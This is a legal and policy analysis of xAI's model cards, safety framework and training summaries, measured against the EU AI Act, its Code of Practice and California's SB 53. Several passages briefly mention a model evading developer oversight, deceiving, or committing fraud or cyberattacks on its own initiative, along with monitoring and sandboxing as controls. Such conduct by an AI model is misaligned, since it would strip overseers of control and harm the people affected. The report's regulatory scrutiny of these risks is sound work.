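# Does xAI's safety documentation meet EU and California transparency rules?

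## Which EU and California rules apply to xAI?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build the Grok family of AI models. The company offers Grok to the public through a chatbot and the social network X, and sells it to developers through a programming interface. Two laws now require xAI to document the dangers of its models and how it addresses them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53 for short (xAI's documents call it the TFAIA), took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers only models with very large training runs. Both laws use numerical thresholds, and xAI's obligations depend on which thresholds it meets, when each Grok model reached the market and, in Europe, a voluntary code that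 xAI signed in part.

### The company and its documents

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The combined company listed on Nasdaq in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI took the name SpaceXAI in February, according to Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's "super intelligence" demand*, or in July, according to SiliconANGLE. On 4 October 2026, Musk announced another name change, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). By December, SpaceX had folded xAI's operations into an AI unit alongside X, according to *OpenAI reverses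 plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

The legal duties fall on the company itself, whatever name it uses, and xAI's own documents differ slightly on that name. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, lists the provider as xAI LLC. SpaceXAI's second version of that summary (2026), dated 12 August, lists it as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), also dated 12 August, describes SpaceXAI as only a trading name of XAI LLC. On either account it is the same company, so its obligations and its signature on the EU code carry over. This would be less clear if the Grok business had been transferred to another SpaceX entity, but the December report describes a reorganisation and mentions no such transfer.

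On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI commits to publishing a model card for each of its frontier models, safety evaluations, and its Frontier AI Framework. A model card describes one model's uses, abilities, test results and safeguards. The framework describes xAI's general method for assessing and limiting severe risks, and has versions dated 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026. EU law requires a fourth kind of document, the training-content summary. The models and cards since Grok 4 are listed below.

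- Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, the date in Microsoft's *Grok 4* catalogue entry. It had no card at first, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted eight days later. The web address of the eventual card carries the date 20 August 2025.
- Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker model, has a card of 19 September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).
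- Grok 4.1 came out on 17 November 2025, the date also on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4.1 Fast followed two days later, according to the copy of xAI's news list on Longterm Wiki.
- Grok 4.20 has a card of 7 April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).
- Grok 4.3 reached Google's cloud service as a preview on 27 May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page. That is Google's date and not necessarily xAI's.
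- Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, the first release after the stock market listing, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. xAI has put two files of its card online, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and a second file with somewhat different wording.
- Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026 with a card, which xAI revised on 17 August, correcting its results on four evaluations.
- Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September 2026, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported.
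- Grok 4.8 had no general release by late November 2026. Musk had planned a limited rollout for the middle of that month, and Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, still listed the model as in reported beta testing on 29 November.

### California's tests: compute and revenue

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties. Most importantly, they must publish a safety framework and follow it.

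xAI gives no compute figure in the Grok 4.6 card's account of training, so the first test rests on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, has put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below California's line. One model is also enough: a company that has trained a single frontier model is a frontier developer, whatever it trains next.

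The duty to publish a transparency report, however, arises model by model, so the compute behind the newer Groks matters too. xAI's documents allow a rough calculation. The company describes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale model family", which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. That gives

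6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

just short of California's line. Two things pull the figure in opposite directions. Ten trillion tokens is only the bottom of the top bracket on the form, and the sum leaves out images, audio, video and reinforcement learning, so the true number could be several times higher. On the other hand, large models often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and that would lower it. xAI mentions work on such components in its account of how a Grok 4.6 checkpoint sped up its own chat service. So the published numbers leave the matter open, though it would be odd if a company that passed 10^26 in 2025 had then used less on what it called its most capable model to date. xAI itself tests Grok 4.6 against the thresholds in its framework, which is how a developer would treat a covered model.

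The revenue test is easier to apply. It includes the revenue of affiliates, which SB 53 defines as any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX throughout 2025, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that SpaceX had taken in $15 billion to $16 billion in 2025, about thirty times the threshold. xAI had also owned X, a business with revenue in the billions, since March 2025. Those facts make it largely irrelevant that SpaceX did not own xAI until 2026, so xAI is a large frontier developer on any plausible reading.

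Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast all came out earlier, so their cards are evidence of xAI's habits but not of its compliance with SB 53. Only Grok 4.20 and later models can be used to test compliance. Grok 4.8 is a borderline case, because the statute's definition of deployment covers making a model available to third parties for use but excludes access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. A closed beta for testers would not count as deployment, but the "soft rollout" to ordinary users that Musk described probably would.

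### The EU's test and its three dates

The AI Act sets two layers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them and requires technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

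The Act presumes that a model belongs to the second group once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A provider that reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is fifty times the threshold. The calculation for Grok 4.5 gives nine times the threshold if every parameter is active, and slightly less than the threshold if only one in ten is. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, and xAI generated such data with its own models, including Grok 4.3.

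xAI's conduct points the same way. It signed the part of the EU's code of practice that the Commission describes as relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. That isn't conclusive, since the Commission lets other providers sign it as an option, but xAI would have had little reason to do so if it meant to contest the presumption.

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

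Grok 4 came out 24 days before the first of these dates. If it reached European users at the same time as everyone else, xAI has until August 2027 to comply for that model. Whether the later date helps xAI depends on what counts as the same model.

### Are the later Groks new models?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of general data. Any changes the same provider makes afterwards, before or after release, count as part of the same model's life. So a fine-tuned Grok 4 under a new name would keep Grok 4's extra time to comply, while a Grok from a fresh pre-training run would have to meet all the obligations from the day it reached the EU market.

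By xAI's own account, Grok 4.5 is clearly a new model, so it does not qualify for the 2027 deadline. xAI's July training summary describes the model's pre-training, enters "Not applicable" in the field for models it depends on, and gives 14 July 2026 as the date it entered the EU market. That was nearly a year after the duties took effect and 19 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

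The same applies to Grok 4.6. In its August summary, xAI identifies the model as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, on the EU market from 12 August 2026, and it issued the summary as version 2 of the Grok 4.5 document. That fits the Commission's approach of treating a model's later development as part of the same model. However, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 had, carried out before the usual fine-tuning stages. If that run were big enough to count as large pre-training in its own right, Grok 4.6 would be a new model. The deadline would be the same either way, because both models came out after August 2025.

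The models in between are harder to classify. Grok 4 Fast has much lower latency and cost than Grok 4, which suggests a smaller network with its own pre-training. xAI writes in the model's card that it pre-trained Grok 4 Fast on a general corpus, but this is weak evidence because it uses nearly the same words about Grok 4.6, which it developed from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint. For Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, the classification depends on whether xAI pre-trained a new model from scratch, which the version numbers don't show. xAI has until August 2027 to comply for any of these models that descends from Grok 4's pre-training run.

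This exemption covers old models, not the company, so it doesn't apply to Grok 4.5 or anything built on it, which are the models xAI now sells as its best. California has no equivalent exemption. It requires a separate transparency report for a substantially modified version, even if the EU would regard it as the same model, although SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Grok 4.6 would be hard to describe as anything else, since it had a longer training run, a new card and higher scores on most of xAI's coding tests.

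### One chapter of the Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns the AI Act's general duties into specific measures. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, help any provider show compliance with Article 53. The third, Safety and Security, does the same for Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It lists xAI separately, as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter.

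xAI explained its choice in a post on X at the end of July 2025. It supported AI safety, it wrote, and would sign that chapter, but it considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Signing the Code creates no new legal duty, because the Act's obligations bind xAI whether or not it signs. Signing changes how a company proves that it has met them. In its answers to common questions about signing, the European Commission says that signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and that its enforcement for them will focus on whether they follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the duties the chapter covers. It must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission expects it to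 explain why those measures suffice, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It also warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

On systemic risk, xAI can point to the Code to show that it complies, and the AI Office can hold it to the chapter's specific commitments. Early on, the office treated incomplete implementation as good faith because companies had had little time. On documentation and copyright, xAI has to make its own case for compliance. In both training summaries, it answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed the Code with its commitments on copyright holders' opt-outs, and describes its own measures instead. Refusing those two chapters was not in itself a breach, but the Commission expects a fuller argument in their place. That argument goes to the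 AI Office, and xAI does not have to publish it.

### What the public can see

Both laws require companies to publish some documents and submit others only to the regulator, which limits the claims about xAI that outsiders can test.

| What xAI must produce | Source of the duty | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | The public, on xAI's website |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | SB 53 | The public; a model card may serve |
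| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for xAI's internal use of its models | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of training content | Article 53 | The public |
| Technical documentation | Article 53 | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model | Article 53 | Those companies |
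| Copyright policy | Article 53 | No general duty to publish |
| Safety framework and Model Report | Safety and Security chapter | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where systemic risk makes one necessary |
| Reports of serious incidents | Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists. Its term "critical safety incident" covers a short list of events and is narrower than the EU's "serious incident". Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office a Model Report on the risks of a particular model. This is a separate document from the model card, though the two may cover the same tests.

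California therefore requires developers to publish their main safety documents, while most of the documents the EU requires go only to the regulator. If xAI's card for a 2026 model omits something that SB 53 requires in a transparency report, and xAI hasn't published it elsewhere, anyone can see that it is missing. SB 53 does let a developer withhold material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. An unexplained omission is therefore harder to defend than a redaction the developer has described.

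The training-content summary is the only document that the EU requires every provider in xAI's position to publish in full. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lack of a public Model Report whether xAI wrote one, or from a well-made model card whether the AI Office received one. Incident reports under both laws are similarly hard to verify. News coverage can show that an event happened, and sometimes that it met the legal definition, but not whether xAI reported it, unless the company or the authority discloses that.

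## Does xAI's published safety framework cover what the rules require?

The latest public version of the xAI framework took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) based it on the EU's Safety and Security chapter, using the chapter's vocabulary, following its sequence of steps and covering the four risks it names. Two footnotes cite the chapter, but the text never mentions California's law, SB 53. Of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover, the June version covers three adequately, four partly and three not at all. The largest gap under both sets of rules is that xAI refers to thresholds and risk tiers but never specifies any of them.

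Signatories must approve their framework at least two weeks before a model reaches the EU market, and xAI says Grok 4.5 did so on 14 July, exactly two weeks after the framework took effect. xAI's management may have approved the text on a different day, but the timing suggests that xAI wrote this version with the EU deadline in mind.

xAI issued the framework in the name of xAI LLC, while the enterprise terms of 27 October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The framework still applies unless that is a separate company that now develops Grok, which would need a framework of its own.

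### The ten subjects in SB 53

The duty is a single sentence with ten parts, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces from the statute. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework must describe how the developer approaches all of the following:

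1. building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
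5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
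8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The legislature required developers to describe their approach but didn't prescribe any test, score or safeguard, so a developer with modest practices can comply by describing them honestly. The description must cover all ten subjects, though, and a developer that leaves one out doesn't comply, even if it covers the other nine well.

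It's less clear what a developer must write about something it doesn't do. The better reading is that a developer that never uses outside assessors has to say so. It might argue that it has no approach to describe, but then the companies with the weakest practices could publish the least. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's reason for acting, because it complained in its findings that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency.

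A developer also cannot satisfy this duty by complying with the EU's rules. Under SB 53, compliance with a designated federal rule counts as compliance with state law, but only for incident reporting. A framework written for the AI Office therefore counts in California only to the extent that it covers the ten subjects.

### The contents the Code requires

The Code's list is more demanding, because it specifies some of the answers as well as the subjects. According to the chapter's text, which the non-profit that published Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* hosts in full, a framework must give a high-level description of the developer's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It must also contain:

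- the trigger points at which the developer will run lighter evaluations between full assessments, with a justification;
- the criteria by which it decides that a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers, with a justification;
- the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier;
- estimates of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, with the assumptions behind them;
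- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed with a model, and if so how;
- the allocation of responsibility for managing risk within the company;
- the process for updating the framework and approving a new version.

A risk tier is a level of danger that the developer defines mainly by what a model can do. The chapter requires the tiers to refer to capabilities and be measurable. For each risk, at least one tier must also lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the developer has decided in advance what it would do if the model reached that tier.

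The chapter lets signatories use other acceptance criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The June framework has the same four risk domains, so xAI has to define tiers for all of them.

### The June framework, item by item

The table compares both lists with the June text and quotes the closest wording for each item. The SB 53 verdicts are about compliance, but the Code verdicts cover only whether each item appears in the public version, since the AI Office may have a fuller one.

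| Required content | Source | Nearest wording from xAI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | SB 53 | "standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001" | Met |
| Defining and assessing thresholds | SB 53 | "When analyzing whether a threshold has been reached" | Unmet: no threshold defined |
| Mitigations based on assessments | SB 53 | "safeguards proportionate to the level of risk" | Partly met |
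| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | SB 53 | "a precondition for release of our models for public use" | Partly met: internal use only implied |
| Third-party assessment | SB 53 | "human expert red-teaming" | Unmet: no outside assessor of model risks |
| Updates and substantial modifications | SB 53 | "We will review this Framework periodically" | Partly met |
| Security of unreleased weights | SB 53 | "encryption of model weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring" | Met |
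| Incident identification and response | SB 53 | "detect, investigate and remediate, as appropriate, serious AI safety incidents" | Met |
| Internal governance | SB 53 | "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | Partly met |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 | "if the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk" | Unmet |
| Trigger points, with justification | Code | "trigger points may include (1) the release of an updated model" | Partly present: no justification |
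| Acceptance criteria and risk tiers | Code | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Absent: tiers mentioned, not defined |
| Safeguards for each tier | Code | "xAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" | Absent: safeguards not linked to tiers |
| Forecasts of reaching higher tiers | Code | "forecasting of general trends" | Absent |
| Outside influence on decisions | Code | "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | Absent |
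| Allocated responsibilities | Code | "designating risk owners" | Partly present |
| Process for updating the framework | Code | "expect significant changes as the capabilities of our models expand" | Partly present: no approval process |

Security is the strongest part of the document. Besides the controls quoted in the table, xAI uses standards based on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems. It supports these with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check how a company's controls worked over a period of time. It also commits to keeping a written Security Goal, reviewed every year, that identifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. SB 53 also covers unauthorised *modification* of weights, which xAI doesn't discuss separately, but limits on who can reach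 the weights help against tampering as well as theft.

The incident section gives a fair idea of what xAI would do if something went wrong. It lists ways to detect problems, including internal testing, automated alerts, staff reports, user feedback and public comments on X. xAI may respond by cutting off accounts, temporarily shutting a system down or holding a post-mortem, and it commits to sending authorities any report the law requires. The section uses "serious" and "critical" without defining either, which matters more for whether xAI reports an incident than for whether it has described its approach.

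The framework only partly meets SB 53's requirement on mitigations. xAI names three safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving it standing instructions in a system prompt, and filtering queries on CBRN topics. But SB 53 requires developers to describe how they apply mitigations based on their assessments. xAI writes that it will deploy the safeguards "as appropriate" and does not connect any test result to a safeguard.

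xAI firmly commits to releasing a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, which closely follows the Code's wording. If the risks are not acceptable, the Code commits signatories to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. xAI says it "may" limit some features to trusted parties, vary features by type of user, or assess the risk again, and it doesn't list withdrawal or recall. xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, while the Code requires one at least before each model reaches the market. The evaluations that xAI makes a condition of release could fill that gap, but xAI doesn't say whether they amount to the full process.

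The framework's update provisions omit the most practical item on California's list. SB 53 requires developers to disclose "any criteria" that trigger a revision of the framework, so a developer without such criteria arguably has nothing to report. But developers must also explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, and that requirement has no such qualification. xAI lists the release of an updated model among the triggers for further *evaluation*, but doesn't say which updates count as substantial modifications. It released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks, so this question comes up often.

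The governance section is two sentences long. It says xAI's structures are "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and include legal and compliance reviews. The incident section adds that the company assigns "risk owners" to mitigate identified risks. The Code presumes an arrangement is sufficient if a board committee oversees risk, executives in research and product own it, an executive without those commercial responsibilities monitors it, and an internal auditor reports on whether the system works. Signatories may organise themselves differently, but they have to allocate all four functions. The June text covers only risk ownership, and it doesn't give the owners' posts or their place in the company's hierarchy.

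### Thresholds and tiers without definitions

xAI refers to "the risk tiers" once, in explaining how it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Thresholds come up in three contexts: deciding whether a new kind of risk is serious enough to track, interpreting evaluation results, and triggering automatic alerts. None of these passages gives a capability, a score or a level of harm. The June text doesn't name a single benchmark either, although it refers to benchmarks for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks. A reader therefore can't reconstruct the thresholds from the tests. The December version did include numerical limits, which xAI dropped.

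Leaving out numbers does not by itself breach California's SB 53, which says that thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" and nowhere requires a figure, so a description in words would do. xAI can also point to some text on *assessing* thresholds, which describes checking evaluation results against other evidence such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), considering how reliable the methods were, adding a safety margin and reaching an overall judgement.

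That is a reasonable account of how to interpret evaluations, but it leaves out the thresholds they are meant to test for. The statute requires the developer to describe how it approaches "defining" thresholds, and xAI gives neither the definitions nor a method for arriving at them. xAI can't easily argue, as another company perhaps could, that its approach is to decide case by case without fixed thresholds, because it writes that its evaluations help determine whether "the threshold" has been reached.

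The lack of a defined threshold also weakens other parts of SB 53. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about that compliance, and both duties are easier to enforce when the framework is precise. If xAI had defined a threshold, outsiders could compare a model's published results with it and ask why the company released the model.

Several of the gaps under the EU rules arise because xAI's published framework doesn't define risk tiers. Without them, a developer can't list the safeguards for each tier or forecast when it will reach the next one. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a developer that compares its risk assessments with the tiers, checks its mitigations against the measured level of risk, and estimates when it may reach higher tiers. xAI's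 process includes the same comparison, but the public text leaves out the tiers.

Part of the explanation may be that xAI followed the Code so closely. The Code gives examples of ways to collect background information on a risk, from web searches and literature reviews to expert interviews and community consultations, and xAI reproduces nearly all of them. It also reproduces nearly all of the Code's example evaluation methods, which range from question-and-answer sets to "proxy evaluations for classified materials", and introduces them with "may include". The Code offers these examples as options for companies to choose from. By copying them, xAI shows that it knows what the EU has in mind, but it doesn't tell readers which methods it chose.

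Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic says the framework sets out a tiered system for evaluating capabilities in cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. Its separate voluntary policy gives an example of thresholds stated in words. Future of Life Institute (2025), analysing that policy as it then stood, listed thresholds called CBRN-3, CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, the last two concerning a model's ability to do AI research by itself. Each marked the most risk that Anthropic considered acceptable under its existing safeguards.

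Anthropic's approach had weaknesses too. According to the same analysis, the company hadn't explained how it defined the thresholds, was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and shared its list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations. A strict reader of SB 53 could object to a framework that did the same. Even so, outsiders knew that particular levels existed and could ask whether a new Claude model had reached one, which they can't do for Grok under the June framework.

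### Catastrophic risk and the four EU risks

The June framework doesn't use the word "catastrophic" and refers instead to significant, severe and systemic risks. This isn't a breach in itself, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to use its terms or cite it, and the EU's concept of systemic risk is in some ways wider. Compliance on this point depends on whether xAI's four domains cover the kinds of incident in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

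The June framework directly addresses the first kind, a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. xAI's models apply "heightened safeguards" to prompts that demonstrate an intent to develop, use or spread such weapons, such as requests about making common chemical warfare agents. This depends on recognising intent, which a careful attacker would try to hide, for instance by splitting a project into innocent-looking questions. xAI commits to making its models more resistant to attempts to remove their safeguards, but says little about requests that are dangerous whatever the user's apparent purpose.

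Another kind is evasion of the developer's or user's control, which corresponds to xAI's loss-of-control domain. xAI lists methods for addressing it, such as training models against deception, testing agents in sandboxes (closed environments where they can't affect real systems) and monitoring them after release. It also calls the exact scenarios speculative.

The remaining kind of risk fits less well. It involves a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. xAI's cyber section focuses on people misusing a model and on models causing disruption "in concert with human actors". An agent that commits large-scale fraud on its own initiative would have to come under loss of control, but the June text mentions neither theft nor extortion. xAI does say that it may identify other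 risks for a particular model. A Californian regulator could accept that flexibility, or could reasonably ask why a risk listed in the statute should be left to xAI's discretion.

The framework also has a gap on the EU side. It names harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, as one of its four domains. The other three each have a subsection on how xAI addresses them, but manipulation has none and is also missing from the section on mitigations. The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 does report an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside CBRN and cybersecurity, so the omission in June looks like a gap in the description and not in the testing. It still matters because the framework's purpose is to describe xAI's approach.

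### Outside assessors and internal use

The June framework falls short of SB 53 on two other subjects, third-party assessment and internal use. xAI had written something relevant on both six months earlier.

In the December version, xAI (2025) cited independent third-party tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also named four organisations whose experts had helped it identify the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon: SecureBio, a biosecurity group; NIST, the US standards institute; RAND, a research organisation; and EBRC, a consortium for engineering biology. The June text omits all of this. It still refers to red-teaming by human experts, who could be employees, and to interviews or panels with experts as possible sources of background information. The SOC 2 evaluations involve outsiders, but they examine information security, not whether Grok could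 help someone make a weapon.

xAI may well still use outside assessors, as the Code generally requires it to. Qualified independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or unless the company has searched for evaluators and failed to find any. The Code doesn't list these evaluators among the framework's contents, however, and their reports belong in the Model Report. A framework that follows the Code's list can therefore omit a subject that SB 53 makes compulsory. This may be how the omission arose, though it is no defence in California.

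The case that xAI covers internal use depends on the meaning of "use". xAI commits to proceed with "the use of the model" only if the risks are acceptable, and the Code's glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. If xAI adopted the Code's definition, it promises to decide whether the risks are acceptable before using a model in-house. The table therefore gives partial credit for deployment review. One of xAI's trigger points, a change in the model's use or its integration into xAI's systems, could also cover internal deployment.

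SB 53's tenth item requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to supervise it. xAI's methods for loss of control would be relevant, but the company describes them for its models in general and doesn't say whether it applies them to models working inside the company. Readers would have to guess what "use" covers from another document's glossary, so the framework doesn't provide the required description. The December version did address internal use, though in one sentence without details: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout."

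xAI already uses its own models internally for training data and engineering work, so a failure to supervise them could affect a model or product before any customer saw it. xAI must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are confidential, so even if they contained everything missing from the published framework, they would not satisfy the separate duty to describe xAI's approach publicly.

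### Is the public text only a summary?

xAI's best reply to most of these criticisms is that the published document isn't the whole framework. Under the Code, this is a strong argument. A signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of approving it. The public version may be a summary, from which the company may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code also specifies a minimum content for the public summary of a Model Report, but not for the summary of a framework. So the AI Office may have a document with four sets of measurable tiers, forecasts and an organisation chart, and the thin public text would be compatible with full compliance.

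Some passages in the June version suggest that xAI has a fuller framework than the one it published. xAI writes that it has developed risk scenarios setting out causes, harms and mitigations, but it doesn't publish them. It refers to "the risk tiers" as if they already exist, and its Security Goal is evidently a separate document. xAI also assessed Grok 4.6 against framework thresholds in that model's card, which suggests that it has set such thresholds.

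Other evidence suggests that the June document is the full framework. xAI never calls it a summary, and refers to it throughout as "this FAIF", its abbreviation for the framework. On its website, xAI says that it publishes "our Frontier AI Framework", with no mention of a longer version. If xAI had a fuller text, it could easily answer its critics by saying so. This is weak evidence, though, since the Code doesn't require a signatory to label its summary, and lawyers often advise against volunteering information. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether xAI has covered the EU items marked absent.

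The same argument doesn't work in California. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the framework itself, which must describe all ten subjects. A developer that redacts anything must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The June version doesn't mark or explain any redactions.

The exception for cases in which even a description would be harmful probably won't help xAI much. It might cover a list of dangerous laboratory steps, but it's much harder to see how national security could prevent xAI from saying whether it uses outside assessors or acknowledging that it has withheld a threshold. Secrecy is also a weak explanation for the missing thresholds, because xAI published some in December.

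If xAI has written measurable tiers and given them to the AI Office, it probably does well on that part of the Code, but it has withheld from Californians something their state's law requires it to describe, without giving the required explanation. If it has no such tiers, it falls short under both the Code and the California law. Showing that a fuller document exists would therefore help xAI with the AI Office but give California's regulator a reason to ask for it.

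A fairly short document could satisfy SB 53, which doesn't require xAI to publish every internal procedure. xAI would need to define its thresholds in words or numbers, and explain its use of outside assessors, its controls on internal use and how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. It could put this in a separate document for California and leave the EU text as it is. Anthropic similarly separated its compliance framework from its voluntary policy.

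The June version appears to have replaced the December version, which xAI wrote expressly to comply with SB 53. The two have the same title, and nothing in the June text keeps the older one in force, even as a separate framework for California.

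## Has xAI updated and followed its framework as the rules require?

xAI revised its framework six months after issuing the December version, well inside California's yearly deadline. But the June version dropped the only two numerical limits xAI had set on releasing a model, and the new text gives no reason for this. That makes it harder to tell whether xAI follows its own framework. The clearest known breach dates from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Outsiders noticed it because xAI had published a limit and then a score on the wrong side of it.

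### The duties after publication

The section of SB 53 that lists the ten subjects, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also governs what happens once a framework is online. A large frontier developer must:

- implement its framework and comply with it;
- review it at least once a year, and update it as appropriate;
- publish any materially modified version within 30 days, together with a justification for the modification;
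- make no materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of the framework or its compliance with it.

A related ban covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and applies to smaller frontier developers too.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim therefore isn't protected. The exception covers only statements, so a company that broke its own release limit through an honest mistake would still have failed to comply with its framework, though a regulator would presumably take the mistake into account.

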